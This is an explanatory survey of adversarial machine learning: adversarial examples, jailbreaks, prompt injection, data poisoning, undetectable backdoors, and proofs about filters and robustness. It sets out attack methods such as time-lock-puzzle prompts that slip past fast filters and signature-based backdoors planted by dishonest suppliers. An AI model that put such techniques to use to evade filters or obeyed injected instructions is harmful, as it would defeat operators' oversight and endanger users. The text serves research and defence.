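# Manipulating machine-learning systems: adversarial inputs, and whether security can rest on models nobody can explain

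## What it means to manipulate or control a learned model

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how machine-learning systems learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. An attacker need not break into a computer or alter its code. For example, a spammer can attack a learned spam filter by rewording an e-mail until the filter lets it through. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject published between 2021 and July 2024.

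### How a model gets its behaviour

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Developers usually start with random weights, feed in examples whose right answers they know, and compute a loss, a number that grows with the error in the model's output. The training program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a small change in each weight would alter the loss. It shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with more examples many times. The result is a very long table of numbers. It contains no programmer-written description of a stop sign that a reviewer could check.

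Training uses calculus to adjust the weights until the loss on a fixed set of examples falls. An attacker with a copy of the weights can leave them unchanged and use the same calculus to adjust the input until the loss rises or the model produces a particular output.

How much harm a wrong output does depends on the kind of system. A classifier takes an input such as a photograph or an e-mail, scores each label in a fixed list and outputs the one with the highest score, so its worst output is a wrong label. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so the model can produce almost anything people can write. Developers first train it on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. They then fine-tune it on sample answers and human ratings,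 partly to make it decline harmful requests. The model learns this tendency to refuse, which is stored in the same weights as everything else it learns, though developers often add separate filters around the model.

An agent is a language model inside a program that treats some of the model's outputs as commands. The program may search the web, send a message or run code, and it feeds the result back to the model as input. A wrong output can therefore lead to a wrong action, and whoever wrote a web page that the agent fetches supplies part of the model's next input.

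### Kinds of attack

An adversarial input is one chosen to make a model give an output its operator did not intend. The best-known kind is the adversarial example, an ordinary input changed so slightly that a person would still judge it the same. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made barely visible changes to photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly. AlexNet then labelled every altered picture in their illustration an ostrich.

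With language models, the attacker usually has no reason to keep the change slight. In a jailbreak, the user writes an input that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by requesting the forbidden answer as a speech by a fictional character who has no rules. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. Someone else plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email that tells an assistant summarising the user's inbox to forward the inbox to a stranger. (NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and uses "prompt injection" more broadly.) Vassilev and colleagues trace many such weaknesses to a design in which a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. They compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes text that a visitor typed into a form.

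Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with training data to change what the model learns. For example, some publishers distribute datasets as lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and change their content before the next developer downloads the data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) reproduces the case of a road-sign classifier that labels a stop sign a speed-limit sign when the sign bears the trigger. Ordinary tests would miss this because their pictures do not contain the trigger. A backdoor can come from poisoned data or from a supplier who provides the finished weights.

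### Threat models

Whether a system withstands any of these attacks depends on the attacker. A threat model describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker may change.

Biggio and Roli classify attackers' goals as violations of integrity, availability or privacy. The attacker may want to get one bad item past a system that otherwise runs normally (integrity), make the system useless to its legitimate users (availability), or extract private information (privacy). For models that generate text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, where the attacker tries to get past the owner's restrictions on outputs. Attackers also differ in whether any error will do or they need a particular one, as a spammer needs the label "not spam".

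A white-box attacker can read the model's weights, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and use them against the original. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on two disjoint halves of a set of handwritten digits. A fairly large share of the adversarial examples made for one network also fooled networks trained on the other half. An attacker may also know about the defences, and an attack designed against a particular defence using knowledge of how it works is called an adaptive attack.

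The permitted changes differ a great deal between applications. A malware author can alter a program only in ways that leave it working, and a person standing in front of a camera cannot edit pixels. Biggio and Roli write the whole attack as an optimisation problem, which for a single input x comes to

$$\max_{x' \in \Phi(x)} A(x', \theta)$$

where Φ(x) is the set of altered inputs the attacker may submit, θ is what the attacker knows and A measures how well the altered input serves the goal. A claim of security is therefore always a claim about some Φ. Much academic work takes Φ to be "every pixel may change by a tiny amount". Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, examined deployed systems with millions of users and concluded that this choice fits practice badly: most of the attackers who matter cannot make such changes, and nothing confines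 them to such changes either. A defence that holds for slight alterations may be worthless against someone who submits a completely different picture.

Security engineers usually try to make an attack take more effort than it is worth, and seldom expect to make it impossible. Evtimov and colleagues recommend the same approach for learned systems. In their trials, attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the model, so locking out anyone who has sent several bad inputs could help. Because attackers may need many attempts, it also matters whether a reported success rate is a share of attempts or a share of targets. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker with 500 attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

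### Two senses of control

People use "control" for two powers over a model, and Evtimov and colleagues use it for both within a few pages. They write that adversarial inputs let adversaries "fully control the model outputs", where control is an attacker's power to bring about an output. Later they write that poor insight into the workings of models "makes it hard to control these models", where control is an operator's power to limit what the model does.

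Let S be the set of outputs the operator finds acceptable, and let R be the reachable set, meaning all the outputs that some permitted input can produce from a given starting point (control theory has a formal version of this idea). The operator has bounded the model if R lies inside S. The attacker wins by reaching any element of R outside S, so an attack is possible exactly when the operator has not bounded the model. Outputs inside S do not violate this bound. For example, a user who can get any French sentence out of a translation program is using it as intended.

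Manipulability is how far an outsider can steer a model through the inputs it accepts or the data it learns from. Controllability is how far a given party can get the outputs it wants, so a claim about controllability means little unless it specifies the party. An operator can have a lot of control over a model and still be unable to limit what the model does. Operators steer language models with text, typically standing instructions placed ahead of the user's words, and this works because the models respond to text. Injected instructions work for the same reason. The operator can restrict what reaches the model or block certain commands from an agent, which partly limits what the system can do but leaves the model itself as manipulable as before.

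### Inputs that arise and inputs that somebody chooses

Developers normally judge a model by its error rate on test inputs from the same source as the training data. If f(x) is the model's label for input x and y is the right one, this average-case error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \neq y\}\big]$$

the probability that a randomly drawn input gets the wrong label. Under attack the quantity of interest is

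$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in \Phi(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') \neq y\}\Big]$$

the probability that a randomly drawn input has *some* permitted alteration that gets the wrong label. The first measures reliability on inputs that arise by themselves. The second measures security against inputs that somebody chooses, and it can be near 100% while the first is near zero. A filter that errs on one message in a million is superb by the first measure. A spammer who has found that one message can send it a million times.

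A small example shows how wide the gap can be. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and assigns one label if the total is above zero and another if it is below. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, the brightness values of a 100-by-100 picture on a scale from 0 to 1, and each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. One picture scores 1. The attacker may change each brightness value by at most 0.02, which is hard to see.

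The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. (Pixels already at full black or white complicate this slightly.) Each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so 10,000 of them lower it by 2, from 1 to −1, and the label flips. If a coin toss decided whether each pixel got darker or brighter, the changes to the score would be the same size but would mostly cancel. Their sum would average zero, and its typical size would be 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth of the effect of the attacker's changes.

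Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an attacker's chosen change can move the score by εmn, where n is the number of inputs, m is the average weight size and ε is the permitted change to each input. The effect of a random change grows only as εm√n when the weights are of equal size. The attacker's effect is large because there are many inputs. With 100 pixels instead of 10,000 and the same weights, the attacker could move the score by only 0.02.

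No feasible number of random trials would find this failure. To flip the label, the coin tosses would have to produce a shift fifty times the typical size, and by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, the chance of that is below one in 10^542. The white-box attacker finds the failure immediately by reading the signs of the weights. A black-box attacker who sees exact scores needs about 10,000 queries, changing one pixel at a time.

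Chosen changes of 0.01 per pixel bring the score to zero, the point at which the label flips. Random noise would have to be about 1 per pixel to do the same, which is the whole range from black to white. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this √n ratio for linear classifiers in general and also worked out the cases between chosen and random changes. For example, an attacker who can change the picture only within a randomly picked 1% of the dimensions needs about ten times the minimum change, or 0.1 per pixel here.

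Modern networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same adding-up to explain their adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation and cast some doubt on it, finding that the networks behaved less linearly along the attack direction than along random ones. The gap between chosen and random changes exists whether or not the explanation is right. In the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues on handwritten digits, chosen changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%, while random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable but still left about half of them correctly classified. Fawzi and colleagues extended their ratio to non-linear classifiers whose boundary between two labels curves only slightly, and their estimates matched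 measurements on deep image networks.

Training on random noise does not prepare a network for noise chosen to fool it. One network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on digits misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate at 86% to 90%. Training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9% for that one method of attack.

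In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek, showed that spammers could defeat linear spam filters by changing a few well-chosen words while keeping the message readable. For some years researchers hoped that non-linear models would resist such attacks. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own non-linear detector of malicious PDF files, got only 0.025% of the malicious files past it, and supposed that its complicated internal transformation was protecting it. Biggio and Roli, who recount this history, point out that the attack suited linear classifiers and was not a serious test of other models. Also in 2013, Biggio, Roli and colleagues published an attack that followed the gradient of the non-linear model itself, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that detectors of this type were vulnerable. Szegedy's group reached the same technique in 2013 and 2014 while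 trying to see what image networks had learned. They had expected that changing a label would take a visible change to the object.

The PDF detector's 0.025% was a true measurement, but it gave almost no information about how the detector would perform against the next attacker. The harder question about manipulation is whether anyone can show, for a given system and a stated threat model, that no permitted input and no feasible tampering with the training data will produce a forbidden output. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs cryptographers rely on, that some theorems even set limits on common defences, and that developers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work. If nobody can show that a system is secure in this sense, operators have to decide whether security can rest on unexplained reliability, which is a good record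 of performance without an account of why the system performs well or where it will stop doing so.

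## What mathematics proves about attacks, filters and backdoors

A theorem can cover every input, every classifier or every filter, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried, but the theorem applies only where its assumptions hold. Most theorems about manipulation concern classifiers, and the earliest are about whether small adversarial changes have to exist.

### Geometry and the existence of adversarial examples

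The linear classifier in the previous section was easy to attack because it had a flat boundary between its two labels and took in 10,000 numbers. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proved that for some kinds of data, no boundary, flat or curved, can keep most inputs at a safe distance.

The simplest case puts the data on a unit sphere, the set of all points at distance 1 from a centre. In three dimensions this is the surface of a ball. A 100-by-100 picture is a point in a 10,000-dimensional space, with one dimension for each pixel. Scaling the pixel values so that every picture is at distance 1 from the origin would put them all on the unit sphere in that space. A classifier divides the sphere into regions, one for each label.

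Take a region that covers half the sphere, and ask how much of the sphere lies farther than ε from it, measured along the surface. The region could have any shape, but an isoperimetric inequality (a theorem about which shapes have the least surroundings for their size) shows that a plain half sphere is the extreme case. Every other region of that size has at least as much of the sphere within ε of it. For the half sphere, the part farther away than ε is at most

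$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

of the whole, where n is the number of dimensions. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.05 this comes to about 0.0000023, or 2.3 millionths of the sphere. In three dimensions, 47.5% of the sphere lies farther than 0.05 from a half sphere. The distance from the equator to the pole is 1.57 in both cases.

This happens because the squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1. With 10,000 coordinates, each one is typically about 0.01 in size. A single coordinate determines how far a point is from the equator, so very few points are 0.05 away, because that coordinate would have to be five times its typical size.

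Now consider any label that the classifier gives to at most half the sphere. The other labels cover at least half, so all but 2.3 millionths of the sphere lies within 0.05 of a point with a different label. An item is safe only if it falls in the tiny remainder, and the chance of that depends on how crowded together the items of its class are. Let V be the highest density of the class compared with an even spread over the sphere. Shafahi and colleagues showed that a random item of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ε, with probability at least

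$$1 - V\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

For an evenly spread class (V = 1), almost every item is vulnerable. If V is above about 430,000, the bound for ε = 0.05 drops below zero and gives no information. Allowing changes of 0.1 would shrink the remainder to about 10⁻²² of the sphere, so the bound would still be informative for classes with much larger V.

Nobody knows V for photographs, but there is reason to think it is large. The theorem holds for every way of dividing the sphere into classes, including the correct one. If pictures of cats were spread out enough for the theorem to rule out robust classifiers, nearly every one of them would be a tiny change away from a picture that truly shows something else, and people would be as easy to fool as machines. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, count the apparent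 robustness of human vision as evidence that a robust image classifier exists.

Real pictures have brightness values between 0 and 1, so they lie in a cube rather than on a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar result for the cube when the total size of the attacker's change is limited. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, as is usual in academic work, their result guarantees almost nothing in high dimensions. They note that some sets nearly meet the bound, so a better proof could not improve it much. They also list ways around the theorems. A classifier that may answer "don't know" can leave most of the cube unlabelled, although an attacker could then push good inputs into the unlabelled part. Adversarial examples may also exist but be too hard to compute.

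High dimension alone does not make classifiers easy to fool. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged pictures of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the change needed to fool every possible classifier then grows in proportion to the size of the picture, so enlarging the picture makes fooling classifiers neither harder nor easier. They also compared digits of 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 numbers per picture) with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs (3,072 numbers per picture). Both sets have ten classes, but classifiers of the photographs were far easier to fool, even after training on adversarial examples. The researchers think the main cause is that photographs vary more than digits do.

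"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" concludes that the question in its title is ill-posed. Every classification problem has a limit on robustness that no classifier can escape, but that limit depends on the data, how changes are measured and the attacker's strength. According to the paper, nobody can work out the limit for real images because the exact properties of the data are unknowable.

### Robust models that no efficient program can find

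If a robust classifier exists, one still has to find it. Bubeck and colleagues set out four mutually exclusive explanations for the fact that all known classifiers of complicated data are vulnerable:

- No robust classifier exists.
- A robust classifier exists, but identifying it takes too much training data.
- A modest amount of data would be enough, but the computation would take too long.
- An efficient method exists and researchers have not found it yet.

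They gave a proof against the shortage of data and a proof that the computation can be the obstacle.

The proof about data starts with a list of candidate classifiers, at least one of which is robust. The learner checks, for each candidate and each training example, whether some permitted change to the example would make the candidate err. A bad candidate fails often, so a few examples expose it, and the number needed to expose every bad candidate grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. A list of 2^d candidates needs on the order of d examples. But the argument leaves out computing time. With d = 300 the list has about 10^90 entries, too many for any computer to go through. Bubeck and colleagues extended the argument from finite lists to continuous families, including data that resembles the output of a neural network.

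To show that computation can be the obstacle, they invented a classification task. Its inputs are points in d dimensions that look like ordinary Gaussian (bell-curve) noise in nearly every direction, but the two classes differ in a small set of secret directions. There, the values for one class cluster at regular positions, like the teeth of a comb, and those for the other class cluster in between. Each comb has the same mean and variance as Gaussian noise, and many of the same averages of higher powers. Someone who knows the secret directions can separate the classes robustly, because the small gaps between the teeth add up over the directions. A learning program has to search for them among exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, and an average taken in a wrong direction looks like noise.

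The proof covers programs in the statistical query model. Such a program uses averages of chosen quantities over the data, each given with a small error, instead of individual examples. Most known learning methods fit this description, including the gradient-based training described earlier. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the number of queries needed grows exponentially with a power of d, even if the answers are extremely precise.

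So far the task is hopeless even without an attacker, whereas real classifiers do well on ordinary inputs. The construction therefore adds one more number to each input, which is 0 for one class and a small value ρ for the other. A simple linear classifier can now read the label off this number and make no mistakes on ordinary data. An attacker who is allowed to change the input by more than ρ can erase the number, leaving the classifier with the original hopeless task. Training a program to reduce its average error favors such shortcuts, so the construction may resemble what happens in practice.

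It is still unknown whether this picture is correct. The proof uses artificial data, and the paper describes a similar proof for natural data as the most important open problem. Such a proof is difficult because researchers do not agree on what a natural distribution of images is. The query model also excludes some learning methods, such as nearest-neighbour classification, which compares a new input directly with stored examples.

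Later the same year, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, replaced the query model with an assumption that cryptographers already rely on. In their task, one class consists of random bits and the other of bits from a generator that only imitates randomness. Anyone who knows the two prime factors of a certain large number can recognise the generator's output. If a standard conjecture in number theory (quadratic residuosity) is true, no efficient program can do so without the factors. The generator produces only a tiny fraction of all possible bit strings, so a truly random string almost always differs from every one of its outputs in many places. The ideal classifier therefore tolerates changes about as large as the inputs themselves, but no efficient program can learn a classifier that tolerates even small ones. The paper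 also adds a case missing from the four explanations, in which a robust classifier exists, and may even be known, but takes too long to run.

A stricter definition of robustness brings the shortage of data back. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, require the learned model to agree with the true rule on the altered inputs too. Suppose the true label is either the first bit of the input or the second, and these two bits are equal in all the training data. No amount of data can reveal which rule is right, yet an attacker who flips one bit creates an input on which the rules disagree. From this idea the authors proved that no class of rules, apart from trivial ones, is robustly learnable from a reasonable number of examples for every distribution of data, even against an attacker who flips a single bit. (This does not contradict Bubeck and colleagues,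 who assume that some classifier keeps the original label under every permitted change. If the other bits carry no information, the two-bit example has no such classifier.)

Robust learning is easier when inputs are evenly distributed. In that case, for rules of the form "all of these bits are 1", Gourdeau and colleagues found that it is feasible when the attacker can flip on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input, and infeasible when the number of bits grows faster than that.

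### Filters that are weaker than the model

An operator who cannot make a model robust may put a filter in front of it to reject dangerous prompts. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied how well this can work in principle. In their setting, the operator does not trust the language model but can send it any number of prompts while building the filter. In use, the filter must stop prompts that lead to harmful outputs, let nearly all innocent prompts through and run much faster than the model. They require speed because an operator with the resources for a filter as powerful as the model could train a new model instead, and because someone would have to make sure that such a filter was itself trustworthy.

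Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996 as a way to send a message that nobody can read until a set amount of computation is complete. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times in a row, keeping only the remainder on division by n after each step. The number n is the product of two large primes. Cryptographers believe there is no shortcut without knowing the primes, and extra processors do not help because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can use them to replace the huge exponent 2^t with a much smaller one. If n has 2,048 binary digits and t is a million, the maker needs a few thousand multiplications instead of a million.

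The attacker in the proof encrypts a forbidden request, using the solution of a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request, suitably encoded, look like a string of random bits. A language model normally uses random bits to pick each token. The attacker generates an innocent-looking prompt with the prepared string in place of those bits, so the prompt has practically the same statistics as any other innocent prompt. The target model recovers the string from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. A filter that has no time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish such prompts from innocent ones. Formally, if time-lock puzzles exist, then for every sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts there are an attacker and a model for which every filter much faster than the model fails.

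This theorem doesn't apply to a filter as strong as the model, because such a filter can do the same squarings, read the request and refuse it. Ball and colleagues also prove that if the attacker and the model share a secret key, or if the model has a public key and only the model holds the matching secret key, then no filter that runs in polynomial time can catch the harmful prompts, even if the filter is far more powerful than the model. Polynomial time is the usual theoretical standard for a feasible computation. These further results apply only to a model that somebody has built to cooperate with attackers.

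The theorem also assumes that the filter cannot read the model's weights in use. The model in the time-lock construction holds no secret, so its weights alone would not help a fast filter solve a fresh puzzle. A monitor that could follow the model's computation as it ran would be much better placed to detect the request, because the model solves the puzzle and has the request in plain form before acting on it. In the versions with keys, the secret is inside the model, and an inspector who found it could decrypt the prompts. The paper concludes only that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety and that black-box access to the model is not enough.

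Ball and colleagues proved that filters also fail to destroy the hidden bits by rewriting a prompt before passing it on, so long as they make only the kinds of edit that a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in generated text) could survive. They add that nobody yet has a fully provable watermark, so this result is more conditional than the others.

The operator could instead check the model's answers. For this case, the paper constructs a model and a measure of harm for which no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from safe ones, even if the filter runs longer than the model. Under this measure, an output is harmful if solving the puzzle inside it would reveal something harmful. The theorem is therefore relevant only where harm is hard to recognise, as in the paper's example of a complicated business plan that quietly leads to the exclusion of certain clients. The paper acknowledges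 that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

They also concede that the models in their proofs behave in a contrived way. Nothing in the paper suggests that ordinary training produces a model that checks its prompts for time-lock puzzles. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real ones before, citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. This is a fair reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it gives no estimate of how often deployed filters fail.

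### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A model's owner can filter what is sent to it, but a buyer who gets a finished model from a supplier also has to consider whether the supplier planted a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back, but the company might still sell a private service to applicants, telling each one how to change a few minor details so that the classifier approves the loan.

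The paper's simplest construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Anyone can check a signature, but without the secret key no efficient program can produce a valid one on a new message. The dishonest company takes an honestly trained classifier and adds a signature checker alongside it. The checker treats one part of the application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the requested amount, as a possible signature on it. The checker overrides the classifier's decision if the signature is valid and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

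An ordinary application has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so the backdoor doesn't change the classifier's accuracy. To catch the company by testing, the bank would have to find an input on which the altered and honest classifiers disagree, which is as hard as forging a signature. The proof applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. Seeing many doctored applications does not help an outsider make another.

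Training the classifier a little further may not damage the backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* shows how to convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs and does not change under further gradient training. The converted network has enough redundancy that altering any single weight does not change the output. The gradient is therefore zero, so training leaves the weights as they are.

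A bank with access to the weights could not forge a signature, but it might still notice a signature checker among them. For one family of models, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a backdoor that is hard to detect even with the weights in hand. These models have a single hidden layer, whose weights an honest trainer sets at random and leaves fixed, training only the layer after it. A dishonest company instead draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Adding a secret vector to any input then flips the sign of every number the hidden layer computes, which flips the decision. Recognising the pattern is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers expect to be hard even for quantum computers. The company can use exactly the training method and data that the bank prescribes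 and tamper only with the random number generator. One weakness of this version is that anyone who sees a doctored input and its original can subtract one from the other to obtain the secret vector.

The result also limits how well robustness can be tested. Suppose a training method always gives a perfectly robust classifier, and a dishonest trainer has an undetectable backdoor for it. The trainer can then deliver a network in which every input has an adversarial example, but which no efficient program can distinguish from the robust one. Any efficient test of the finished network will pass the backdoored one almost as often as the honest one, so the test is either unreliable or so strict that honest networks fail it too.

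The proof that a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone who reads the model's weights covers only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) likewise notes that the 2022 work left the question open for general models under white-box access. Kalavasis and colleagues extended undetectable backdoors to arbitrary networks and to language models, but their method relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling programs that is still far too slow to use.

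Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the 2022 paper did not compare the holder of the key with an attacker who has no key. In the lattice-based construction, an efficient attacker without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no special power.

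Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor that gives a dishonest trainer such power in deep networks with some restrictions. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range. The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix that turns n numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences by much. Because the first layer compresses its input, some pairs of distinct inputs must produce almost the same output. The dishonest trainer chooses the matrix so that they know a vector they can add to any input while barely changing the output. Under standard assumptions about lattices, an outsider cannot efficiently find any pair of inputs that collide nearly as closely. When m is much smaller than n, even an inspector with unlimited computing power would be unlikely to distinguish the matrix from an honest one. The backdoor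 would suit someone who wants a false match, since it makes different inputs look alike and does not flip the label of a slightly changed one.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how a buyer could remove a backdoor that no test can find. They compare this to washing your hands without first looking for germs.

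Their method develops an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, one chooses a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. Each of the three calls has about a 15% chance of error, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if nobody knows which inputs the program gets wrong.

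The same can work for a learned model if the true labels have enough structure. When they follow a linear rule, for example, the buyer can calculate an input's label from the labels of several random points, chosen so that each point by itself looks like ordinary data. The model must be accurate on ordinary data to pass the buyer's tests, so its answers at those points are mostly right. An attacker who controls the input still cannot control the random points. Goldwasser and colleagues proved guarantees of this kind for labels close to linear functions, to polynomials and to a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. These guarantees do not depend on how the model works inside.

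The theorems hold only if the true labels have the assumed structure. The paper shows that some assumption about the data is unavoidable, and it presents the theorems as preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day protect practical models. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs or the right answers to questions in English have a suitable structure.

Randomised smoothing, which averages a model's outputs over noisy copies of the input, looks similar but is weaker against a dishonest supplier. The noisy copies are all near the original input, so the supplier can corrupt the model's outputs for every input near a chosen one without a noticeable loss of accuracy. The 2022 paper had proved that smoothing neutralises backdoors that make only small changes to the input, provided the defender knows a bound on the size of the changes. A supplier who knows how much noise the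 defender will add can design a backdoor that makes larger changes.

### Backdoors that come in through the training data

A supplier can write a secret into the weights or the random numbers. An attacker who can only tamper with training data has less control, and Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this makes a large difference. He considers backdoors whose triggers follow a general rule, such as containing a certain grammatical pattern. Blocking one trigger doesn't stop the attacker, who can write another, so the defender needs to know the rule.

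Kaneko assumes that the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. The attacker labels inputs that satisfy the rule with one response and the rest with normal responses. For the backdoor to work on new triggers, the training program must have learned the rule from those examples. A defender with an equally large labelled sample from the same distribution can therefore run the same program on it and get a model that recognises triggers as accurately as the attacker's does. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from examples is also too hard for the attacker to install this way. Signature-based backdoors can be both easy to install and hard to reconstruct because they are not installed through training labels.

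He tested this on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. One secret rule depended on whether the number at a certain position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacked models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders with equally large samples reached 85% to 93%. The other rule multiplied each of the 16 numbers by a secret weight, added the results and used the remainder after dividing by 1,024. Learning such a rule is a problem related to lattice cryptography. Attackers and defenders both scored about 50% on it, no better than guessing. The attacked models classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

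The proof assumes that the defender can read the weights, knows the training procedure and has labelled triggers that are representative of the attacker's. In practice the triggers are the hardest of these to get, and an attacker can make them rare. Kaneko tried to get them with an existing program that searches a backdoored model for likely triggers, given the response the backdoor produces. Using its results, defenders could reconstruct rules that required up to eight secret strings to appear together. With ten strings, most attempts failed to reach 95% accuracy within the 10,000 examples allowed.

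The theorem also does not help a defender notice that a model has a backdoor, which is a different task from reconstructing a rule. It does not cover an attacker who optimises the poisoned inputs themselves around a secret key, because information then enters through the inputs as well as the labels. Within its scope, though, it is one of the few theorems that favour the defender. It means that the undetectable backdoors of 2022 are a danger from dishonest suppliers and do not show what an outsider could do by planting text on the web.

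### Some model, or this one

The geometric theorem covers every classifier, so someone could apply it to a particular model without inspecting the weights. They would only need to know how widely the data are spread, but nobody knows this for real images.

The theorems about computation and filters, by contrast, are existence results. Bubeck and colleagues proved that there is a distribution of data on which efficient learners fail, and Ball and colleagues proved that there is a model that fast filters cannot guard. Such results rule out general guarantees. If time-lock puzzles exist, no company can truthfully promise a fast external filter that protects every language model, but the theorem doesn't rule out a filter that works well for one model.

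For backdoors, the difference depends partly on who trained the model. A laboratory that trains its own network, using random numbers it generated itself, does not face the dishonest supplier of the 2022 paper, although its data may still be poisoned. A buyer does face that supplier and cannot rule out a backdoor by testing the delivered network, at least for the kinds of network the proofs cover. The buyer could instead ask for proof that the supplier carried out the training correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues considered this in 2022 and warned that the proof would also have to cover the random numbers and would take the supplier considerably more work than the training. They also warned that it would not help a buyer who relies on the supplier to design the training.

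A single working adversarial input is enough to show that a given network is vulnerable, but showing that the network withstands every change in a stated set requires a proof about its weights. Such proofs exist for some networks and some kinds of change, and none of the theorems above rules them out for an honestly trained model.

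## Measuring how far prompts can steer a language model

Some researchers have tried to measure how far prompts can steer a particular language model, using definitions from control theory, the branch of engineering behind cruise control. Control theorists describe a system by its state, which changes over time, and by a control input, which somebody chooses. In cruise control, the state is the car's speed and the control input is the throttle. An output is reachable from a starting state if some control input leads the system from one to the other. The system is controllable if every output is reachable from every starting state.

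Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied these definitions to language models. The state is all the text so far, and at each step either the controller or the model adds a token to it. The researchers excluded the trivial case in which the controller writes the desired output itself. They also assumed that the model always picks the most likely next token, which removes chance from the definition. An output is reachable from a text if adding some prompt to the text makes the model continue with that output.

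Nobody can check every output from every text, so they defined a statistical measure, k-ε controllability. It needs a collection of pairs, each made up of a starting text x₀ and a target output y. A model is k-ε controllable on that collection if

$$\Pr\big[\,y \notin R^k(x_0)\,\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where R^k(x₀) is the set of outputs that prompts of at most k tokens can reach from x₀. If a model meets this condition with k = 10 and ε = 0.03, prompts of ten tokens or fewer can steer it to at least 97% of the targets.

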